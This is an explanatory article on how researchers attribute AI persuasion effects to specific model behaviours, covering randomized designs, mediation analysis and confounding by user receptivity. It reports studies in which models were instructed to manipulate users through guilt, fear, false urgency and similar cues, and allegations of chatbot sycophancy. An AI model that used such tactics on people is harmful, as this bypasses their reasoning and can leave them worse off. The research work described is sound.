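# Attributing AI persuasion effects to specific model behaviours

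## The question: which of a model's behaviours changed the user's mind?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can change what people believe by talking with them. Researchers use randomized experiments to measure whether a conversation changed people's opinions and by how much. Attribution is the further problem of working out which of the model's behaviours in the conversation caused the change.

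In an invented example, a team asks two thousand people how strongly they support a ban on wood-burning stoves in cities. Half of them then discuss the ban with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and the other half read a short neutral description on cards. Afterwards, the chatbot group's support is 12 points higher than the card group's on a 100-point scale. In the transcripts, the chatbot quotes figures on air pollution and hospital admissions, and also warns users about what the smoke would do to their children's lungs. The experiment worked as intended, but it was designed only to compare the chatbot with the cards, so the team cannot tell whether the figures or the frightening warnings caused the difference.

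Figures and fear are both tactics, a tactic being any identifiable thing the model does in a conversation to influence the user.

### The basic experiment

Real studies look much like this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Google DeepMind uses on its own models. Each participant first rates a belief from 0 to 100, for instance about a public policy, and is then randomly assigned to a group. Some participants chat for at least five exchanges with a model that has a hidden goal of winning them over to one side and is told to use particular manipulative tactics. Others chat with a model that has the same kind of goal but is not told to use those tactics, and is told not to invent misinformation or deceive. A control group reads written arguments on flip cards instead of chatting with a model. Everyone then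 rates the belief again and makes a few choices with apparent stakes, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus payment.

What the result means depends on the control group. The flip cards in the DeepMind design are one-sided, so the comparison measures a model's effect beyond that of slanted reading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instead used a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and took the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards. The studies also score opinion change differently. Akbulut and colleagues use each participant's first rating to classify the change. After talking to a model that favours the policy, a participant who goes from 30 to 70 has "flipped", while one who goes from 60 to 90 has "strengthened" an existing view. The researchers then compare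 how often each happens in each condition.

Random assignment allows the difference between groups to be read as cause and effect. People vary in how sure they were beforehand, how much they know, and how easily they give way in an argument. Random assignment doesn't depend on any of these traits, so in a large sample the groups are alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured. Any later difference between them must therefore come from the condition or from chance. The average difference in outcome caused by assignment to one condition rather than another is the total effect. It includes every route by which the chatbot might have worked, such as the figures it gave, the fear it aroused, its politeness, or the time people spent on the subject.

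Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, list three background assumptions that must also hold: each experimental condition must be well defined, one participant's assignment must not affect another's answers, and every participant must have some chance of being assigned to each condition. For chatbots, they add that the system must stay the same throughout. If a model's replies to later participants drew on what had worked with earlier ones, the two groups would not have received the same treatment.

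### Potential outcomes

Statisticians write all this down in terms of potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each condition, including the one they never experienced. Let t be 1 for the chatbot and 0 for the cards. Y(1) is the rating a given person would end up with after the chatbot, and Y(0) the rating the same person would end up with after the cards. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because each person goes through only one condition. Averages are another matter:

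total effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0]

E stands for an average, T for the condition a person got, and the vertical bar for "among people who got". The middle expression compares the same people under two conditions. The right-hand expression is the average in one group minus the average in the other, and random assignment justifies the second equals sign.

The notation needs another variable to represent tactics. In *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) use M(t) for the value an intermediate factor would take under condition t. Here, M(t) is the tactics a person would meet under that condition. For example, M(1) might be "figures and fear", and M(0) might be "neither". Y(t,m) is the rating the person would give if we set the condition to t and the tactics to m. Y(1) is then short for Y(1, M(1)),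 and Y(0) for Y(0, M(0)).

Written out in full, the total effect for one person is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Both slots change at once. The question about fear is about a different quantity:

Y(1, figures and fear) − Y(1, figures only)

In the stove experiment, the team did not set the tactics to "figures only" for any group, so the second term is missing. A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the chatbot used both tactics with everybody, and average support was 62 after the chatbot and 50 after the cards. Each row below gives a different account of what the chatbot's tactics do, with the average rating that would follow from each combination of tactics.

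| What is going on | Figures and fear | Figures only | Fear only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures persuade, fear does nothing | 62 | 62 | 50 | 50 |
| Fear persuades, figures do nothing | 62 | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| Figures persuade, fear puts people off | 62 | 66 | 46 | 50 |
| Each works only alongside the other | 62 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Something else about the chat persuades | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

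The team sees only the 62 in the first column and the 50 from the cards, and both numbers fit every row. A larger sample would make them more precise but wouldn't rule out any of the five accounts. The accounts have very different consequences, though. If fear puts people off, a developer who removes the fear appeals makes the chatbot *more* persuasive. If each tactic works only alongside the other, there is no good answer to which of the two changed people's minds, because removing either one removes the whole effect.

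The notation also relies on an assumption, stated explicitly by Imai and colleagues, that the outcome depends on the value of m and not on how m came about. A fear appeal scripted by researchers must therefore affect a person just as it would have if the model had produced it unprompted. This is far from obvious in conversation, where a remark that follows naturally from what someone has just said may affect them differently from one delivered on a schedule.

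### Mediators and confounders

Real transcripts are less uniform than those in the table. Some contain figures but no appeals to fear, and others appeal to fear without giving figures. Sorting them by tactic and comparing the ratings can mislead, as a diagram with four labels helps to show: *condition*, *tactics*, *belief* and *user*. One arrow runs from condition to tactics and another from tactics to belief. A third runs directly from condition to belief, to cover anything else about the chatbot that affects belief.

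Tactics are the mediator here, meaning that the assigned condition changes them and they in turn change the outcome. For Imai and colleagues, a mediator must come after the treatment and before the outcome, and beyond that the choice depends on the theory under study. In their flu vaccine example, a virologist would look at the antibodies the vaccine produces, but a social scientist might look at the consent form, where parents read about risks that could put them off a second dose. Researchers studying chatbots can likewise choose to count factual claims or record whether the model appealed to guilt, but a finding about one behaviour does not show the effect of the other.

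The fourth word, "user", has an arrow to belief, because people differ in how they respond to argument, and another to tactics, because the model's replies depend on what the user types. The user's character is therefore a confounder, meaning that it influences both the tactic and the outcome and so produces a correlation between them that isn't an effect of the tactic. For example, a worried parent mentions a child's asthma, and the chatbot responds with a fear appeal. That parent may already have been readier than most to back the ban. If so, comparing transcripts with and without fear appeals would credit the appeals with a difference that existed before the conversation. If worried parents were instead more stubborn than most, the error would run the other way. In Fresh and Shin's more detailed account, the user's traits shape the user's replies, which become part of the conversation's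 history, and that history shapes the model's next message, while the same traits also affect the final outcome.

Random assignment prevents users' characteristics from influencing which condition they are in, but those characteristics can still influence both the tactics the model uses and how much the user is persuaded. Mediation analysis, the usual statistical method for splitting a total effect into its routes, has to assume there is no such confounding, an assumption called sequential ignorability.

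### Persuasion, manipulation and two kinds of harm

People who ask whether a model's figures or its appeal to fear changed a user's mind usually suspect that one was fair and the other was not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides most of the vocabulary for this distinction. It uses persuasion as the broad term for influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition of manipulation does not require intention, unlike an older philosophical account quoted in the paper. That suits research on language models, because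 researchers can check a transcript for a false claim more easily than they can establish what a model intended.

Whether a message cites figures or evokes fear is not enough to tell the two kinds of influence apart. El-Sayed and colleagues count cherry-picking among the mechanisms that can do harm, so a true statistic may still mislead. They also accept that good reasoning includes relevant emotion, so it can include an accurate warning about a real danger. They use "fearmongering" to mean exaggerating or inventing a danger. The two kinds of influence also often occur together, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

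They separate the harms in a similar way. Process harm is the wrong done by influencing someone in a way that bypasses their reasoning, whatever the result. Outcome harm is a change in belief or behaviour that leaves the person worse off. Either can occur without the other. Good reasons may persuade someone to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to, in which case the outcome is bad though the process was fine. A manipulative appeal that has no effect on the user is a process harm without an outcome harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation leads to outcome harm only if the attempt succeeds and the change is against the person's own interests.

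Akbulut and colleagues turn the two harms into two measurements. For process harm they look for eight manipulative cues, meaning tactics on a fixed list of manipulative ones, which a language model marks as present or absent in each response:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which set "us" against a disparaged "them"
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
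- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The cue rate is the share of responses with at least one such cue. The stand-in for outcome harm is the change in participants' beliefs and behaviour, which is called "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because fair arguments may have produced some of it. A study can therefore find a high cue rate and a large change in belief in the same conversations without showing whether the cues contributed to the change.

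### What depends on the answer

Developers need attribution when they decide which behaviours to train out of a model. El-Sayed and colleagues propose mitigations aimed at particular mechanisms, such as classifiers that detect manipulation in a model's output. One reason they start with process harms is that manipulation makes bad outcomes more likely, so reducing it addresses a cause of many later harms. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which behaviours cause which outcomes. If people change their minds because of the figures a model cites, removing its fear appeals ends a process harm, which is worth doing for its own sake, but people's beliefs will change just as much. Reducing that effect would be harder, because citing evidence is also much of what makes a chatbot useful. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) gives "more targeted mitigations" as an aim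 of DeepMind's measurements, and targeting mitigations requires some idea of which behaviours cause the harm.

Attribution also affects how well a developer can judge a model from its transcripts before release. At that stage the developer can generate as many conversations as it likes, but has not yet seen how the model affects the public. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that if process and outcome were strongly associated, observable behaviours could serve as a pre-release measure of a model's manipulative impact. An association might be enough to forecast that impact, so long as the new model and its users resemble those in the study. Using it to decide which behaviours to train out is much less safe, because a model can lose those behaviours and keep whatever was actually changing people's minds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers checks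 for severe risks, emphasises outcome harms and compares the model's effect on people with a non-AI baseline and with earlier models.

The question also matters in court. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite some models' sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users. Private plaintiffs make similar allegations about specific behaviours. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will probably depend on causation.

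The dispute over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, illustrates this problem. His parents' *Complaint* against OpenAI alleges defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited his statements to the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. In the diagram's terms, OpenAI argued that the user was a confounder, because someone already at risk might both steer a conversation towards dark subjects and come to harm without it. Whether that is right in a given case depends on Y(1) − Y(0) for one person, which no experiment observes. Experiments estimate average effects, and a plaintiff who blames flattery in particular would need the average effect of flattery, which a comparison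 between a chatbot and a set of cards does not provide.

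## Why tactics and outcomes are confounded even in a randomized experiment

Researchers who randomly assign participants to a chatbot fix its model and instructions, but not the messages it will write. The model and instructions together form what Fresh and Shin call a conversational policy, a rule that produces the next message from everything written so far. Every participant in the condition faces the same policy, but each writes different replies and so receives different messages.

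Fresh and Shin illustrate this with an imagined study of how incivility affects attitudes to democracy. Random assignment puts a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll in the same condition, where the chatbot is instructed to be uncivil. The therapist soon calms things down, and most of the conversation is civil. The troll opens with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily worse. Comparing the uncivil conversations with the civil ones would largely mean comparing trolls with therapists, and the two groups probably saw democracy differently before the conversations began.

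The same problem arises in persuasion. Suppose some users are receptive, or fairly ready to change their minds on the subject, and others are resistant. A resistant user rejects the model's opening argument, so the model tries something else, perhaps an appeal to guilt. A receptive user agrees with the opening argument, so the model has no reason to change tactics. Receptivity is therefore a confounder, like the parent's worry in the stove example, and nothing ensures that receptive users are spread evenly between conversations with a guilt appeal and those without one.

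Some direct evidence links users' replies to how far their beliefs move. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) sorted the replies of 238 people who had talked to a manipulative AI into five kinds. The larger the share of a person's replies that went along with the AI, the further they moved towards the belief it was promoting (a correlation of 0.28). People who more often confronted the AI about its intentions changed less in either direction. The study observed these replies rather than assigning them, so part of the correlation may come from belief change affecting replies, because someone whose mind is already changing has less reason to object. Whichever way the effect runs, the replies help predict the outcome, and they are also part of the input from which the model generates its next tactic.

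### A guilt appeal that works and seems to backfire

An invented example shows how large the error can be. A chatbot talks to 1,000 receptive users and 1,000 resistant ones. It appeals to guilt with 10% of the receptive users and 60% of the resistant ones. The appeal raises the chance of a belief change by 5 points in both groups, from 50% to 55% among the receptive users and from 10% to 15% among the resistant ones.

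| | Receptive | Resistant | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who got the appeal | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| How many changed their belief | 55 (55%) | 90 (15%) | 145 (20.7%) |
| Users who did not get it | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| How many changed their belief | 450 (50%) | 40 (10%) | 490 (37.7%) |

A researcher who has only the transcripts and outcomes sees that 20.7% of users who got the appeal changed their beliefs, compared with 37.7% of those who didn't. The appeal therefore appears to reduce belief change by 17 percentage points, when it actually increases it by 5.

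The missing 22 points come from who got the appeal. Receptive people make up 14.3% of the users who got it and 69.2% of those who didn't, and without any appeal a receptive person is 40 points more likely than a resistant one to change belief. In general, for an example of this kind:

apparent effect = true effect + (difference in receptive share) × (difference in baseline chance)

−17 = 5 + (14.3% − 69.2%) × 40

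None of the terms on the right-hand side shrink as the sample grows, so with two million users the researcher would get the same wrong answer with a very small margin of error.

The randomized comparison in the same experiment would still be sound. Suppose the team had also run a condition in which the chatbot never appealed to guilt but was otherwise identical. In that condition, 600 of 2,000 users would change their beliefs, compared with 635 in the original. The difference of 1.75 percentage points is the correct total effect of allowing, but not requiring, this chatbot to appeal to guilt. It is smaller than 5 points because only 700 of the 2,000 users got the appeal.

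A much weaker tendency to adapt would still mislead the researcher. If the chatbot used guilt with 30% of receptive users and 40% of resistant ones, the appeal would seem to add 0.6 points, and the researcher would probably conclude that it has no effect.

The error can also make a tactic look more effective than it is. A model may persist with tactics that users respond well to. For example, it may continue a guilt appeal when a user admits to feeling bad about the issue, and drop the subject when a user bristles. If the two rates are swapped, so that 60% of receptive users and 10% of resistant users get the appeal, 345 of the 700 users who get it change their beliefs (49.3%), compared with 290 of the other 1,300 (22.3%). The 5-point effect then looks like 27 points, and a guilt appeal with no effect would still seem to add 22.

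This second kind of bias has a close parallel in text-message crisis counselling. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) gives the example of a helpline whose more successful counsellors use more positive language. A congenial client draws positive language out of a counsellor and is also easier to satisfy, so the correlation is weak evidence of how a cheerful counsellor would do with someone in a difficult situation. In the paper's large set of real counselling conversations, simple comparisons often overstated how much a counsellor's behaviour contributed to the outcome.

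A model may use guilt appeals only on people who resist and give more evidence to people who seem interested. Guilt would then look useless and evidence powerful, even if the two worked equally well. This is one possible explanation for the negative correlation that Akbulut and colleagues found between guilt appeals and belief change.

### Thirty years of the same problem in psychotherapy

Psychotherapy researchers met this problem when they correlated how often therapists used particular techniques with how much clients improved. Techniques that practitioners thought obviously important, such as interpreting a client's feelings, showed no consistent link with improvement. In *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998) attribute much of this to responsiveness, the adjustment of a speaker's behaviour to what the other person says and does. They contrast it with "ballistic"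 action, which a person settles at the start and carries through regardless of events. They argue that no therapist works ballistically, but that researchers often analyse therapy as if therapists did.

The argument assumes that depressed clients differ in how much they need to work on a negative self-image, and that a good therapist gives each of them about the right amount. Since more would help nobody, the correlation between the amount a client gets and how well the client does is close to zero, even if the work is essential. The correlation can also be negative. If a poor self-image is especially hard to treat, the clients who need the most work on it will get the most and still do worst. Kramer and Stiles (2015), in *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*, describe a similar case in which therapists may have to repeat and rephrase their interpretations for clients with little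 insight, who also tend to improve less. Interpretations would then correlate with poor results even where they help.

Stiles and colleagues describe a real study that fits this pattern. In 1986 Piper and colleagues studied therapists' interpretations about the important people in a patient's life. Most of the correlations with outcome were indistinguishable from chance, and many of the rest linked more interpretation to patients getting worse. After seeing the results, the team proposed that therapists had been responding to what different patients needed.

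An explanation that can account for positive, null and negative results needs independent support, and this one has some. Kramer and Stiles review a series of studies that recorded therapists adjusting to their clients. In one, psychodynamic therapists gave more interpretations to clients with mature psychological defences and more plain support to clients with immature ones. If clients with mature defences also do better, this would tend to make interpretation look more effective than it is, so the bias need not always be in the same direction, even within one profession.

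Tactics and outcomes are confounded even in randomized trials of therapy. A trial can randomly assign clients to cognitive or psychodynamic therapy, but the therapist still makes adjustments within each therapy. Kramer and Stiles add that therapists watch for signs of improvement and change what they do accordingly, so the outcome affects the treatment. Even an experiment on a single technique can mislead, because people compensate. In a 1981 experiment that Stiles and colleagues describe, interviewers used four contrasting styles with mothers whose children had been referred for help, and obtained very similar amounts of information and feeling in different ways. A chatbot told to avoid guilt appeals may likewise rely more on another tactic.

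None of this depends on good intentions. Stiles and colleagues point out that cross-examiners and torturers may respond to many of the same things in a person as therapists do.

According to Stiles (1994), in *Drugs, Recipes, Babies, Bathwater, and Psychotherapy Process Outcome Relations*, two critics thought the problem was merely technical. Silberschatz believed that more complex measures would solve it, and Sechrest believed that more complex analyses would. Stiles replied that he had followed Sechrest's suggestions and got no better result, and that the fault lay in how researchers interpreted their correlations.

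The guilt example suggests that both sides are partly right. A researcher who knew which users were receptive could compare equally receptive users and would find the 5 points exactly, so the critics are right that one failed reanalysis doesn't show that every analysis must fail. But this comparison requires a measure of whatever the speaker was responding to, and a therapist responds to tone of voice, posture and half-finished sentences that no coding sheet records. The critics' position is stronger for text chatbots, which respond only to text that researchers can keep. Whether that text is enough depends on the methods of statistical adjustment.

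The remedies that psychotherapy researchers came up with are less help than one might hope. Kramer and Stiles examined 178 works that cited the 1998 article and found that 120 only acknowledged the problem, for instance to explain a disappointing result. The other 58 engaged with it. Kramer and Stiles sort the responses into six kinds:

- showing that therapists and clients do adjust to each other
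- measuring responsiveness with rating scales
- describing exchanges closely, case by case
- rating how good the work was instead of counting techniques
- designing therapies that build in adjustment to the client
- extending the idea to related fields such as online therapy and supervision

They concede that none of these directly answers the question "what works?". Ratings of quality, such as how well therapist and client work together, do predict outcomes, on this account because raters give high scores when the therapist did the right thing at the right time. But the scores don't record what the therapist did. Ratings of how skilfully a chatbot handled each user might also predict belief change quite well, but a developer couldn't use them to identify which behaviour to remove.

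### How far do language models adapt to the user?

If a model used guilt equally often with every kind of user, differences in users' receptivity would not bias a comparison of transcripts with and without guilt. The size of the bias therefore depends on how much models adjust their tactics to the user, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with people and also generated conversations in which a second language model played the participant. Under instructions to manipulate, the tested model's cue rate was 30.3% with real people and 64.5% with simulated ones. When it had a persuasive goal but no such instructions, the rates were 8.8% and 22.3%. The researchers think the gap is probably due to real and simulated participants behaving differently in conversation. But some of it may come from the prompt, since they say that with no real person reading the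 output, they could prompt the model to act more adversarially than was acceptable in the human studies. Their simulated participants had either high or low resistance to the model's suggestions, so comparing cue rates between those two groups under identical instructions would be a cleaner test of whether participants' behaviour affects the model's tactics.

Other experiments give strong evidence that models react to what users say. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), about two thirds of the 266 participants debated controversial topics with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was instructed to take the opposite side. The model gave way more than the participants did. Its position moved by an average of 1.19 points on a five-point scale, while theirs moved by 0.87, hardly more than the 0.75 in a control group that only read a statement. When the model also had personal information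 about the participant, it moved by 1.48. About 40% of the messages in which users reasoned, appealed to emotion or told a personal story were followed by a shift in the model's stance.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) isolates this tendency more cleanly. It gave models a counterargument either as a user's objection in the second turn of a conversation or as one side of a dispute to judge neutrally. All but one of the models accepted the counterargument more often when it came from a user. Both studies measure the position a model takes, not the tactics it uses, but a model that has conceded half its case can hardly keep arguing the same way.

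The best evidence on the other side comes from a direct study of tactics. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, covering four subject areas and 15 styles of user response, such as venting, correcting the model, arguing and telling anecdotes. A language model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. Appeals to logic were the most common technique whatever the user's style, and the overall mix of techniques was much the same across styles but varied far more by topic and model. For example, encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health and 19.6% of replies overall. Qwen3, a Chinese model, used positive emotional appeals 11.1 percentage points more often than the average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards logic and evidence.

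That is only partly reassuring, because there were exceptions. Models paid compliments 16.4 points more often to users who told anecdotes, and cited evidence 11.8 points more often in response to factual questions. These gaps are comparable to the ten-point gap that almost hid the guilt appeal in the example above, so they could badly distort a comparison if anecdote-tellers were also much easier or harder to persuade. The users were also all simulated, and writing style is not the same as receptivity, since someone can argue fiercely and be close to changing their mind. The models had no instruction to persuade anyone, so they had less reason to switch tactics when a user held out.

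A model with more practice at persuasion may well adapt its tactics more. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models without guidance used crude and repetitive rhetoric, often without success. No single strategy worked best in every context, and training models to choose a strategy to suit the context made them more persuasive. If that holds generally, the models developers most need to worry about also produce the transcripts that are hardest to interpret.

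Few studies have directly measured whether a real user's resistance makes a persuading model change its tactics, but a method exists. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), researchers rewrote messages that real people had sent to an AI coach and ran them through the model again with the rest of the history unchanged. Any systematic difference in the replies must then come from the rewriting. Unlike a therapist, a model can be given the same conversation repeatedly, so a persuasion study could turn a user's grudging reply into a friendly one, generate a few hundred continuations of each version, and count the guilt appeals.

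### Topic as a confounder

Topic matters more than user style, but it can also be a confounder, because it influences both the model's tactics, as Poungpeth and colleagues found, and how far people move. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, the task and the strength of people's initial belief both strongly influenced whether they changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues found that the odds of flipping someone's belief were higher with a model given manipulative instructions than with flip cards, by a factor of 3.4 in finance, 2.1 in public policy and 1.4 in health. Part of that spread reflects the cards, which were unusually persuasive in health. Akbulut and colleagues say the rest may be because the model behaved differently in each domain, people were more receptive in some domains than in others, or both.

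Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations about mental health and 1,000 about marketing. It offers encouragement in half of the mental health conversations and a tenth of the marketing ones. Encouragement has no effect on anyone, but 10% of people change their beliefs in the mental health conversations and 30% in the marketing ones. When the two sets are pooled, belief change follows 13.3% of the conversations with encouragement and 22.9% of those without, so encouragement appears to reduce belief change by nearly ten percentage points. Assigning topics at random would not fix this, because each topic would still have its own mix of tactics and its own rate of belief change. Pooling transcripts from several models creates the same problem, because models differ both in how often they use each tactic and in other things that affect persuasion.

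Topic is easier to control for than receptivity, because researchers know the topic of each conversation and can compare conversations on the same one. This works less well when users choose the topic. Participants in the health study chose whether to discuss sleep, digestion or inflammation, so their choice may reflect how much the problem was bothering them. Users also steer conversations within a topic. Two users might discuss the same ban on wood-burning stoves, with one asking about heating bills and the other mentioning a child's asthma. If the dataset lists both conversations under "stove ban", researchers will compare them as if they were alike.

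## What mediation analysis estimates and what it must assume

Mediation analysis splits a total effect into the routes through which it occurs. Most social scientists who use it have followed a method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. Their paper had over 17,000 citations on Google Scholar by 2010, according to Imai and colleagues.

Suppose a team randomly assigns users to a chatbot with instructions to manipulate them (T = 1) or to a plain chatbot with the same persuasive goal but no such instructions (T = 0). M is a score for how heavily the chatbot used guilt, and Y is how far the user's belief moved. The recipe fits two straight-line regressions to the data:

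M = constant + a·T + error

Y = constant + c′·T + b·M + error

The coefficient a is the effect of the condition on guilt. The coefficient b is the extra belief change that goes with one more unit of guilt among users in the same condition. The indirect effect, a × b, is the part of the total effect that runs through guilt. The direct effect, c′, is the effect of everything else about the manipulative chatbot, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

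Baron and Kenny also told researchers to check first that the total effect was not zero. Imai and colleagues show that this check is unnecessary, because effects can cancel out. A chatbot might persuade people by making them feel guilty while something else about it puts them off by an equal amount, so the total effect would be zero even though guilt had changed people's views.

### How the recipe goes wrong

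Random assignment makes the estimate of a trustworthy. It does not do the same for b, because the amount of guilt in each conversation depends on how the user behaved. The size of the resulting error is easiest to see in an invented world with the true effects built in. Let U be the user's receptivity, which nobody measured, and let e and e′ be random noise:

M = αT + γU + e

Y = τT + βM + δU + e′

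The true indirect effect is αβ and the true direct effect is τ. Among users in the same condition, T is constant, so guilt varies only because of γU + e. A regression that compares users who met more guilt with users who met less therefore also compares people of different receptivity. In a large sample, the estimate of β approaches

β + δγVar(U) / (γ²Var(U) + Var(e))

The added fraction is the within-condition covariance between guilt and the unmeasured influence δU, divided by the variance of guilt. It is zero if receptivity does not affect the chatbot's use of guilt (γ = 0) or does not affect belief (δ = 0).

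Suppose the manipulative instructions add 2 units of guilt (α = 2), each unit of guilt moves belief by 1 point (β = 1), and everything else about the instructions moves it by 1 more (τ = 1). Receptive users' beliefs move further (δ = 3), and U and e each have a variance of 1. The table gives the recipe's results for a chatbot that uses more guilt on resistant users (γ = −1) and for one that uses more on receptive users (γ = 1).

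| | Truth | Recipe, more guilt for resistant users | Recipe, more guilt for receptive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one unit of guilt | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Indirect effect | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Total effect | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The total is correct in every column, so checking it would not reveal the error.

The direct effect is wrong too, even though the team randomized the condition. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with the example of a calculus course in which some students get weekly quizzes, which make them study more. A student who studies as many hours without quizzes as another does with them probably loves maths more. Comparing students with equal hours therefore makes the quizzes look worse than they are.

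The same thing happens when the regression compares users who were exposed to equal amounts of guilt. The plain chatbot uses that much guilt only on fairly resistant users, so with γ = −1 its users are on average one unit less receptive than the manipulative chatbot's users. That unit accounts for 3 points of belief change, which the regression adds to the true direct effect of 1, giving an estimate of 4.

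In Simonsohn's example, the recipe exaggerates the indirect effect. With a chatbot that turns to guilt when users resist, we should expect the recipe to understate the effect instead. Simonsohn mentions this opposite error only in a footnote, as something that could occur "for some odd reason".

The recipe can give the wrong answer even if b is free of confounding. Both a and b are averages across users, and their product need not equal the average of each user's own a times b. Bullock, Green and Ha warned psychologists about this in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010). Suppose that for half the users the manipulative instructions produce a guilt appeal, but guilt has no effect on them (a = 1, b = 0). For the other half the instructions produce no guilt appeal, though one would have worked (a = 0, b = 1). Guilt persuades nobody, so the true indirect effect is 0, but a and b each average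 0.5, so the recipe gives 0.25.

Fu (2024), in *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects*, writes out the missing term:

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

In the example, the covariance is −0.25, which exactly cancels the recipe's 0.25. The covariance would be positive for a chatbot that chose its targets well. If the chatbot used guilt on exactly the half of users who respond to guilt, the true indirect effect would be 0.5, but the recipe would still give 0.25. The recipe would therefore understate the role of guilt most for the chatbots that use it most skilfully.

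### Natural and controlled effects

In the recipe, "indirect effect" means a product of two regression coefficients. Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) gave definitions that do not depend on any regression. These use the potential outcomes Y(t,m) and M(t), where M(t) is now the amount of guilt a user would encounter under condition t.

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

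natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The natural indirect effect is the change in outcome when everyone talks to the manipulative chatbot and only the amount of guilt changes, from what the plain chatbot would have used on each user to what the manipulative one would use. The natural direct effect is the change when the amount of guilt used on each user stays at the plain chatbot's level and everything else switches from the plain chatbot to the manipulative one. The two add up to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) is subtracted in the first and added in the second, so it cancels. Researchers can instead measure the indirect effect with the plain chatbot. The two methods will split the total differently if guilt works better coming from one chatbot than from the other.

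The controlled direct effect sets guilt to the same value for everyone, with a separate effect for each value. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (Kim, 2022) describes the natural direct effect as disabling a path and the controlled direct effect as setting a variable. A filter that blocked every guilt appeal would set m to 0 for all users, so a developer considering one needs to know about Y(1, 0), which appears in the controlled effect. *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser, 2012) credits Pearl with the general rule that controlled effects suit policy decisions and natural effects suit the study of mechanisms.

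The choice of which effect to estimate can reverse a developer's decision, as in this example adapted from *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022). Two chatbots, one plain and one manipulative, appeal to guilt with the same half of users. The appeal does nothing when the plain chatbot makes it, but moves belief by 10 points when the manipulative one does, because that chatbot has first used other tactics that make users susceptible. Nothing else has any effect, so the total effect is 5 points. The natural indirect effect is zero because each user's exposure to guilt appeals is the same with either chatbot. The controlled direct effect without guilt appeals is also zero, so filtering them out would remove all 5 points. A developer who looked only at the natural indirect effect would leave them in.

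Miles warns against subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect and calling the remainder an indirect effect. The remainder mixes mediation with interaction, which occurs when a tactic works better in one condition than in the other.

### Sequential ignorability

Imai and colleagues proved that researchers can estimate the natural effects if sequential ignorability holds. The assumption has two parts. X stands for the characteristics that researchers measured before the experiment began, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

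1. {Y(t′,m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given X = x
2. Y(t′,m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and X = x

The first part of the assumption is that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the condition they are in is unrelated to the tactics they would encounter and to how they would respond. The second part is that, among people who also share a condition, the tactics they encountered are unrelated to how they would respond to any combination of condition and tactics. Every amount of guilt must also have some chance of occurring in each condition, for people with any given set of measured characteristics.

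Given all this, the theorem supplies the one average that no group in the experiment displays:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₓ Σₘ E[Y | M = m, T = 1, X = x] × P(M = m | T = 0, X = x) × P(X = x)

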